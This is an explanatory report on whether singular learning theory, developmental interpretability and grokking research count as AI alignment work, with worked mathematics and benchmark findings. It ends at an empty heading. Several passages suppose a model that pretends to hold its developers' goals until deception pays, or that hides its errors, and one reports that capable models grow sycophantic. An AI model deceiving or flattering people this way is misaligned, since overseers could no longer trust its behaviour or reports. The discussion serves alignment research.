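# Are singular learning theory, developmental interpretability and grokking research alignment work?

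## The question, and four tests for answering it

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, that explains learning by the geometry of a model's errors. Developmental interpretability applies the theory to neural networks to track how structure forms inside them during training. Networks sometimes grok, meaning that they fit their training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly succeed. Statisticians could study all three topics for their own sake, but over the past few years researchers who worry about dangerous AI have taken them up. Funders have paid for such work as AI alignment research, most prominently at the nonprofit Timaeus.

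Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems too capable for people to check by hand. Research on how networks learn does not obviously qualify. It may be general deep learning theory that is called alignment because alignment funders pay for it.

A good deal of money depends on the answer. According to a page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, which Timaeus's founders launched with others, became public in July 2026. The British government also funds alignment research through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the £27 million Alignment Project and has a first round of 60 grants. OpenAI, which contributes about £5.6 million of that £27 million, lists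 computational complexity, game theory and information theory among the project's topics, so the alignment label already covers mathematics with much older and wider uses.

Careers also depend on the answer. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the borders of a field shape what its members read, whom they work with and whom outsiders treat as experts. Anyone reassured by the number of people working on alignment will also want to know how many of them study something that would make a dangerous system less dangerous.

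### How networks learn, and where alignment comes in

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. For any setting w of the parameters, the loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss at w and η sets the size of the step.

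The examples in this process are the training data. Developers want the network to succeed on data it has never seen, which is called generalisation, and a low training loss does not guarantee it. A network trained on a few thousand sums can get them right by storing the answers or by learning to add. Both solutions give the same answers on the training sums, but only the network that adds will get new sums right. Which solution training finds depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

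Traditional theory explains this poorly. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders of Timaeus, describes the problem in a talk (Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*). In the classical formula, the extra error on new data grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of examples, so a network with a billion parameters should generalise badly. In practice, such networks generalise much better than the formula predicts.

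Gradient descent is hard to analyse, so singular learning theory studies an idealised Bayesian learner instead. This learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings rather than choosing one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. The result is the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. Real networks do not learn this way, and Hoogland accepts that this leaves a gap, so researchers have to check each prediction on networks trained by gradient descent.

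This research would be interesting even if nobody worried about AI. It bears on alignment because training underdetermines a model's goals, just as it underdetermines how the model does arithmetic. Two models can have the same training loss even if one behaves well because it has picked up the goals its developers intended, and the other because it is pretending until it reaches a setting where pretending no longer benefits it. Many researchers doubt that behavioural tests could tell the two apart, which is one reason for pursuing mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of the computations inside a trained network. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the hope that knowing the algorithm a model runs will make the model easier to predict and steer.

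A theory of impact is the stated chain of steps by which a piece of research should make AI safer. For learning theory, the first step might be a theory of inductive bias that lets developers predict which solution training will find. They would then choose training data that leads to the intended solution, and the resulting model would stay honest when nobody is checking. Each step can fail separately, so research could succeed at the first without making progress on the last.

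### Four tests

There is no agreed definition of alignment work. This report uses the four tests below, which were made for this comparison and are not a standard in the field.

1. Purpose: do the authors aim to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and do they say how the work would do it?
2. Question: is the thing they study specific to misalignment, or is it learning in general?
3. Use: has a result changed a decision in the training, evaluation or deployment of an AI system?
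4. Addition: would ordinary machine-learning research have produced the result at about the same time?

The purpose test is close to the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Their definition is wider, since it includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. It also doesn't require an account of how the research would reduce harm. That account matters here because anyone can state an aim. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that researchers have a reason, for example in grant applications, to describe advances in capability, meaning what a system can do, as advances in safety. They add that work from a famous safety researcher or a safety team often passes as safety work by association.

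Subject matter is harder to fake, but it is difficult to decide how broadly to define it. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that wanting to understand deep learning scientifically is too broad a criterion. He thinks most research on optimisers, the algorithms that carry out gradient descent, will mainly help people build better optimisers. He instead proposes a grid. One axis runs from average performance to worst-case misbehaviour, and the other runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal cognition. Research counts as alignment research to the degree that it lies near the worst-case, cognitive corner. The science of optimisation sits at the average-case end, and mechanistic interpretability is much closer to the alignment corner. A theory of learning could go in either place, depending on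 whether its results concern the training process or the particular model it produces.

Use is a strict test for a young field, and failing it early proves little. Hoogland compares the field to steam engineering. After a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which explained what engineers had been doing, came decades later. The comparison supports patience with theory, but it also shows that practical safety measures came before the theory, which counts against the view that fundamental science has to come first.

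Verdicts on the addition test are the least certain, because nobody can observe what research would have happened without the alignment funding. We can still check whether groups with no interest in alignment published the same finding, how far apart the publication dates are, and whether the tools already existed elsewhere.

An invented case shows how the tests can disagree. A group with an alignment grant finds an easily computed quantity that rises some hours before a language model acquires a new ability. The group explains that developers could use it as a warning before a model learns to deceive them, so the work passes the test of purpose. But the quantity rises in the same way before a model learns long division, which means the group has studied learning in general. A company then uses the quantity to abandon unpromising training runs early. This changes a training decision, so the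 result passes the test of use, though the benefit is a smaller computing bill. Two months later, a team that works on training costs publishes nearly the same thing, so the grant brought the result forward by two months. If the company instead used the quantity to choose a run for closer inspection, and stopped it because the model had begun to hide its errors, the result would have contributed to safety, even though the mathematics, the subject and the rival team were the same. A total score out of four would conceal this difference, so the verdicts are better kept separate.

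### Whether the line can be drawn at all

The tests assume that research can serve alignment more than it serves capability. The strongest reason to doubt this comes from Hoogland, who maintains that every practical technique for aligning a model is an existing deep-learning technique with different data. Hoogland's examples come in pairs:

| Technique | With data for capability | With data for alignment |
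|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next piece of text | Internet text: pretraining | Example demonstrations of helpful or harmful behaviour: instruction and safety fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs | Automatic checks of mathematics and code: training in reasoning | People's preferences between answers: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) |
| A model rewriting its own training data | Mathematics and coding problems: synthetic data | A written set of moral principles: constitutional AI |

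Hoogland has also written the claim as a formula, Alignment ⊆ Capabilities, meaning that the methods of alignment are a subset of the methods that make models capable. The next step in the argument is that data matters more than the other ingredients. Training one network design on different data yields completely different models, while different designs trained on the same data often develop similar internal representations. On this view, alignment means choosing the right data, and its foundation is a science of how data shapes a network. If that is correct, the question test is much weaker, because alignment researchers would need to understand learning in general.

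The pairs in the table are real, and they cover most of what developers do to align models by training, but not work outside training, such as monitoring a model in use. Even when two aims share a method, a study of that method may help one aim more than the other.

Ngo reaches a related doubt by looking at effects. RLHF made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Interpretability lets people inspect a model, and may help them get more capable behaviour from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, kept some of its theoretical work secret because it thought publishing could advance capabilities. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard the problem is. By February 2026, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo listed "alignment research"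 itself among the concepts too vague or confused for clear thinking about advanced AI.

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite position in 2024. They define AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals "empirically separable" from general advances in capability, and they propose to measure that separation. They start with many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks, put every benchmark on the same scale, and extract the first principal component, the single direction along which the models differ most. It accounts for about 70% of the variation, and a model's position along it is that model's capability score. They then compute, across models, the rank correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, and they treat any correlation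 below 0.40 as low.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Developers could raise such scores by training a bigger model and then report the gain as progress in safety. The paper's term for this is safetywashing. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning that they told users what they wanted to hear, and the safety score for sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.67. Small differences in how a property was measured could also change the result greatly. Two measures of calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20, because the formula for the first includes accuracy.

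*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) has since applied the criterion, taking its safety benchmarks from the analysis by Ren and colleagues and calling them "safetywashing-proof". Newer measurements support the general finding but suggest that label is optimistic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, in some cases negatively. The clear exceptions were tests of refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones), whose scores moved in opposite directions, as their designers intended.

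Whether a benchmark meets the criterion can also depend on which metric a researcher reports and how many models are in the study. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model classifies records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records correctly classified as safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16 across the same 20 models, but at 0.85 across the first nine.

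A more basic objection is that safety, in one sense, depends on capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as assessing the potential for harm. In that sense, GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 just because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. But the criterion can still hold if "separable" means only that safety does not improve automatically as models grow, which seems to be how Ren and colleagues use the word. More capable models do far worse on their measure of hazardous knowledge, and they count it as a sound safety benchmark.

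The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hoogland's claim is about methods and the criterion of Ren and colleagues is about results. An experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* fits both. OpenAI compared three models that differed in a middle stage of training, where the choice of data was meant to affect alignment, and found no significant difference on tests of science and programming. The method was ordinary deep learning with different data, as Hoogland describes, and the intervention left general capability about the same.

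Learning theory is harder to measure this way. Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, and a theorem about inductive bias has no score to correlate with anything. Their criterion can apply only to methods people later build from the theory, such as a way of choosing training data that makes a model less deceptive without making it better at mathematics.

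## Singular learning theory as statistics, before 2023

Singular learning theory began as an answer to a problem in statistics, more than two decades before anyone presented it as alignment research. For a well-behaved model with d parameters and n examples, the expected extra error on new data is about d/(2n). Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, dates the proof to between 1920 and 1940. This classical formula makes the success of billion-parameter networks puzzling. But the proof assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, which is not true of neural networks.

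Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, worked out a replacement in the late 1990s. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) contains a general formula in which a number λ replaces d/2, where d is the number of parameters. In ordinary models λ equals d/2, and in neural networks it is smaller. The proof uses algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that equations define. Japan's education ministry supported the early work, and a database run by the country's National Institute of Informatics lists two later grants to Watanabe, covering 2000 to 2006, under branches of informatics. His book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) presents the theory as a tool for statistics and information science. Neural networks are one of the applications it lists, along with mixtures of probability distributions, hidden Markov models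 and several others.

Few people outside Watanabe's circle took an interest. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet recalls an "extremely niche subject" and guesses that ten times as many people were following it by 2024. Murfet and Susan Wei, both then at the University of Melbourne, did much to bring it to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argued that deep networks are the kind of model the theory was built for, and that deep learning researchers had mostly ignored it. Murfet later joined Timaeus, but the paper's stated aim was a mathematical theory of deep learning, motivated by the puzzle of generalisation.

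None of this work passes the test of purpose. The theory would exist without the alignment field, so the field can claim credit only for what people later did with the mathematics.

### Regular and singular models

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a non-zero rate. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change, is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular.

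A straight-line model is regular because changing the slope or the intercept always changes the line. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows to a bell curve around the best parameter values.

One of the smallest possible neural networks has one hidden unit and two weights, a and b. It predicts a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero. If the quantity to predict has nothing to do with x, so that the best prediction is always zero, the network is at its best when a = 0, whatever b is, and when b = 0, whatever a is. Its best settings therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point, and no bell curve has that shape, however much data there is. Moving along either line leaves every prediction unchanged. Where the lines cross, changing either weight alone has no effect on the predictions, but changing both does.

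Larger networks also have a more routine kind of slack. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. This alone makes the network singular, but it applies to nearly every setting of the weights, and Murfet told AXRP that if it were the only kind of slack, it would be a boring technicality. The theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts of slack. For instance, a solution that uses only a few of the hidden units can leave the weights of the others partly free.

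### The learning coefficient

Watanabe measures slack by volume. Let w₀ be a best setting, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss at any other setting w. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose excess loss is below ε, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

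where c is a constant and the logarithm, like all those below, is natural. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and when m = 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many settings remain almost as good as the best. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give a useful informal reading: λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves.

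The simplest case is K = w₁² + w₂². The settings with K < ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. So λ = 1 and m = 1, and halving ε halves the area. With d squares instead of two, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Every regular model has this value, because suitable coordinates turn the excess loss near its best setting into a sum of d squares. If a model has ten parameters but K is the sum of the squares of only eight, then λ = 8/2 = 4.

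For K = w₁²w₂², the sum becomes a product. Up to a constant factor, this is the excess loss of the network a·tanh(bx) close to the point where its two lines cross. The condition K < ε now means that |w₁w₂| < √ε, which describes a cross with thin arms. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

When ε is very small the logarithm dominates, leaving 2 · ε^(1/2) · (−log ε). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Both functions have two parameters, but the share of the square that stays within the tolerance differs enormously:

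| Tolerance ε | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

When the parts of K involve separate parameters, two rules from Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, give the same answers without the integral. The function w² has λ = 1/2. For a sum, the learning coefficients add, so w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1. For a product, λ is the smallest of the factors' coefficients, so w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because both factors have that coefficient. In w₁²w₂⁴, the factors have coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

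Steepness makes no difference to λ. If K is 100(w₁² + w₂²), the disc's area is a hundred times smaller, but it still halves when ε halves. Murfet and Wei's paper uses this point to argue against the popular explanation that models generalise because their solutions are "flat", as measured by the curvature of the loss. The amount of curvature in a direction affects only the constant c, while the number of directions with no curvature affects the exponent λ.

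### Computing λ for a network

Most loss functions are not simple sums or products. For these, Watanabe mainly uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka about analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point. Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic function, piece by piece, into a product of powers. The change also rescales volume by a factor that is also a product of powers. If a coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as u^h in the volume factor, then (h + 1)/(2k) is a candidate for λ. λ is the smallest candidate over all the pieces, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in one piece.

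Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* does this for a network with two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), when the true function is again zero. The piece that determines λ has the loss u₁²u₂⁶u₃², up to a positive factor, and the volume factor u₁u₂³u₃. The candidates for λ are 2/2, 4/6 and 2/2. The smallest is 4/6 and it occurs once, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. A regular model with the same four parameters would have λ = 4/2 = 2.

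Such calculations are hard to scale up. Murfet told AXRP that each model used to take one PhD student. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi has found exact values for several families of simple networks. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) showed how to estimate λ numerically from data when the true distribution is unknown.

This statistical work has continued independently. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026), at the University of Osaka, derived a general bound and explained it as shopping on a budget. When there is one input and one output, and the true function is zero, the number of output weights is the most items a shopper may buy, and the number of input weights is the budget. The shop has one item at each price, and the prices are the exponents of x in the series for the hidden unit's function,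 which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The number of items the budget buys, counting fractions, is an upper bound on 2λ. For the network with two hidden units, a budget of 2 buys the item that costs 1 and a third of the item that costs 3. That makes 4/3 items, so λ is at most 2/3, which is the value Watanabe had proved. The bound matches the known values when there is a single input, but is sometimes too high when there are two or more. The paper's introduction is mostly about choosing between statistical models, but it also cites recent measurements of λ in language models as a reason to want exact values.

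### From volume to learning

The learning coefficient controls how a Bayesian learner's predictions improve. Let L_n be the average loss on the n training examples. The learner gives each parameter setting w a weight of e^(−nL_n(w)) times its prior. The sum of these weights over all settings is the probability that the model as a whole assigned to the data in advance. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower free energy means the model predicted the data better.

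A rough calculation shows where volume comes in. The factor e^(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where it is well above. So the total weight is roughly e^(−nL_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), the volume of settings within 1/n of the best. By the volume law, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

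Here O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. The full proof takes more work because the training loss differs randomly from the true loss, and that difference is hard to control where the best settings cross.

For a regular model, λ = d/2, and the two leading terms become the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between statistical models. Under BIC, a large network almost always loses to a small model, because its penalty grows with every parameter. Murfet and colleagues call applying BIC to neural networks a mathematical error, because its derivation holds only for regular models. They estimated λ for a ReLU network with 21 parameters, for which BIC would use 10.5. Their estimates rose from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555 as they made the true function more complicated. With 1,000 examples, these values make the penalty λ log n about 4 instead of 73. The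 gap between the estimates and 10.5 is far too large to be noise. The rise is weaker evidence that a more complicated true function increases λ, because each step is smaller than the standard deviation of most of the estimates, which is a little over 0.02.

The free energy formula also gives a law for generalisation. The expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from adding it, and the λ log n term increases by about λ/n. The expected Bayes generalisation error, which is the expected loss on new data beyond the best achievable, is therefore about λ/n. In the regular case, this is the usual d/(2n). For Watanabe's network with two hidden units and 1,000 examples, it is about 0.00067, a third of the 0.002 calculated from the parameter count. Whether the law explains why practical networks generalise is disputed.

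The early versions of these theorems require realisability, which means that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe's later versions relax this to a condition on how much the loss varies between examples, but that condition can fail when a singular model cannot reproduce the true distribution, and the free energy can then behave differently. No language model reproduces the true distribution of human text, and Murfet and Wei's paper lists unrealisable data among the open problems. The theorems also require the loss to be analytic, which it need not be for ReLU networks. The same paper reports nearly identical estimates when ReLU is replaced with a smooth function that closely imitates it, so failing this requirement may not matter much in practice.

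λ also depends on the prior. If the prior gives positive probability to the area around the best settings, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, is zero at the singular points. With this prior, Watanabe gives λ ≥ d/2, so the advantage disappears. All the formulas are asymptotic, which means they become accurate as n grows, with no guarantee of how large n has to be.

### Internal model selection

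Statisticians normally use free energy to choose between separate models. Watanabe's 2009 book applies the same reasoning within a single model by comparing regions of its parameter space, which is known as internal model selection. Around each solution, the free energy has the same form as before, but with that solution's own loss and λ. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Lau and colleagues later named the λ of an individual solution the local learning coefficient (LLC) and devised a way to estimate it in large networks.

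Suppose that a network has two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 5. Solution B is slightly more accurate, with a loss of 0.29, but has λ = 20. If we ignore the lower-order terms, their free energies after n examples are

F_A = 0.30n + 5 log n
F_B = 0.29n + 20 log n

With 1,000 examples these come to 334.5 for A and 428.2 for B, so nearly all the posterior probability lies around A, even though B is more accurate. B's advantage in accuracy, 0.01n, grows in proportion to the data, while its disadvantage in complexity, 15 log n, grows more and more slowly. The two are equal at n ≈ 14,360, and beyond that more of the posterior probability lies around B than around A.

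The change is abrupt because the odds between the two regions depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds are about 25 to 1 for A at 14,000 examples and about 320 to 1 for B at 15,000. So 7% more data moves almost all of the probability from one solution to another, which may be far away in parameter space and work quite differently.

Such a jump is called a Bayesian phase transition. The term comes from physics, where water freezes at the temperature at which ice becomes the state with the lower free energy. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call the number of examples at which the jump happens the critical sample size. They expect such transitions generally to go towards lower loss and higher λ, as the one from A to B does. Researchers also use "phase transition" for a sharp bend in a curve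 recorded during training, which can occur without any jump in the posterior.

The lower-order terms can move the critical sample size considerably. If they add 10 more to B's free energy than to A's, the transition happens about 1,100 examples later. Chen and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that the formula is exact only in the limit of large n. A phase transition happens at a finite n, and it may be impossible to tell from theory alone whether the formula is accurate there. Murfet conceded on AXRP that, from theory alone, it had been reasonable to doubt whether the jumps would happen even in toy models.

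When two solutions have the same loss, the terms in n cancel and λ determines which solution is favoured at every large n. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ as n raised to the difference between the two λ values, up to lower-order terms. If A and B were equally accurate, the odds in favour of A after 1,000 examples would be about 10^45 to 1.

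Therefore, if a model with the intended goals and a model that only pretends to have them are equally accurate, a Bayesian learner with enough data will favor the one with the lower learning coefficient. But the theorems don't imply that this is the model with the intended goals. If the pretending model needed less of the network's capacity, more data would only make it more probable.

### The gap between the posterior and gradient descent

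The theorems do not cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that engineers use, which estimates each slope from a small batch of examples.

In the theorems, n counts the examples that have shaped the posterior, whereas a training run proceeds in steps and often goes through the same examples many times. Murfet said on AXRP that the relation between n and training is unclear, so 14,360 examples can't be matched to a particular point in a run.

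The λ/n law also applies only to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. If the learner picks the most probable setting or the best-fitting one, the error still falls in proportion to 1/n, but with a different constant that in singular models is generally larger than λ. To measure this difference, Murfet and colleagues trained four small networks by gradient descent, then averaged over many settings of each network's last two layers while keeping the earlier layers fixed. Averaging reduced the constant by between 9% and 58%. So part of the benefit that the theory attributes to singular models depends on averaging, which ordinary training does not do.

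Chen and colleagues note that a phase transition in the posterior, a jump from one solution to another, may not have a counterpart in training either, for example if the two solutions are far apart or a region of high loss separates them.

The people who brought the theory to deep learning have been open about this. In 2020 Murfet and Wei's paper listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an important open problem, and cited work suggesting that the noise in SGD might make it behave somewhat like a sampler from the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues for using the theory in alignment, accepts that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. In January 2026 Wang and Murfet still called the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", although they regard their own experiments as evidence for it.

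The rule for a gradient step uses only the slope of the loss at the current setting, not λ or n. A run that has settled at the bottom of the basin around A may have no downhill path to B, even with 20,000 examples, by which point the posterior has already moved there.

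## Grokking as a safety test case, 2021 to 2023

Gradient descent sometimes reaches a better solution late in training. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI used the term "grokking" for cases where small networks reached one long after fitting their training examples almost perfectly.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to complete tables of operations such as addition or division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The networks trained on a random share of the table and were tested on the rest.

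In the paper's main example, a network trained on half the entries in a division table got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half, and it showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000.

The wait for generalisation depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other techniques the team tried. The team left weight decay out of the main example to show how late generalisation can begin.

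The paper does not argue that its work is relevant to alignment. It recommends the tables as an easy way to test theories of generalisation, since the experiments can be repeated on one graphics processor. Others followed up a clue in one of its plots, which showed the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. In that plot, the numbers lay around a circle.

### How a one-layer network adds

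Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, studied grokking as an independent researcher. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) posted a first analysis, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, online in August 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the following January. They reverse-engineered a network that had grokked addition modulo 113.

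The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. An attention step moves information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, 512 ReLU units transform it, and a final matrix turns the result into 113 scores called logits, one for each answer. The network's output is the answer with the highest logit. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 sums. Every training step used all of them, so each step was one epoch, a full pass through the data. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

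The trained network adds numbers by rotating points around circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it places each number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/113. The calculation then has three steps.

1. The first matrix converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. This is easy for a network, because a table with 113 entries can hold any function of a.
2. The attention step and the ReLU units multiply these values together and combine them, which adds the two angles:

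   cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b
   sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

3. For every candidate answer c, the final matrix rotates back by the angle of c:

   cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θ_a + θ_b) cos θ_c + sin(θ_a + θ_b) sin θ_c

The last expression equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and the network uses it as the score for c.

The sum 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. One of the frequencies this network uses is k = 14. At that frequency, 50 sits at 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°, because 14 × 50 = 700 = 6 × 113 + 22. By the same calculation, 80 sits at 103/113 of a turn, or about 328°. The two angles add up to 125/113 of a turn. A full turn changes nothing, so it can be dropped, just as 113 is subtracted from 130. That leaves 12/113 of a turn, or about 38°. The number 17 sits at the same angle, because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12. When c = 17, a + b − c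 is 113, so the angle for a + b − c is 14 full turns and its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

A single frequency leaves some near misses. The answers 9 and 25 are each 8 away from 17, and 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one turn of 113, so both score 0.998. The network gets round this by adding up the cosines for five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five peak at the right answer, and they disagree elsewhere. With equal weights on the five, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

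| Candidate answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Sum over the five key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 13 or 21 | −1.000 | −2.34 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

The answers 1 and 33 are the closest rivals of all, and they score only about half as much as 17.

People can read patterns into a large set of weights, so the value of this account depends on how well it was checked. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did the task better than the network it describes. Deleting the key frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%. In 433 of the 512 ReLU units, a simple formula in one frequency accounted for over 85% of the unit's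 variation. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

### Watching the circuit form

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. After Nanda and colleagues identified the circuit in the fully trained network, they measured how much of it was already present in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two such measurements, which they call progress measures.

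The logits for all 12,769 pairs can be written as a sum of waves in a and b. The restricted loss is the loss when every wave is deleted except a constant and those that carry the cosine and sine of θ_a + θ_b at the key frequencies. If it is low, the circuit could do the sums alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should hardly damage them. If the excluded loss is high, the network has come to depend on the circuit even for sums it had once memorised.

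The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from memorised answers to the circuit, but training and test loss alone don't reveal this change for 8,000 epochs. Test loss stays high because the remains of the memorised solution still spoil the answers to new sums. Test accuracy jumps suddenly only when weight decay removes these remains in the cleanup phase.

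Grokking needs fairly specific conditions. In this set-up it never happened without weight decay or some other pressure against complicated solutions. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. They trace it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. A long delay before generalisation therefore seems to be a feature of certain training set-ups, and a poor guide to how often large models will surprise their developers.

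### Why memorisation gives way

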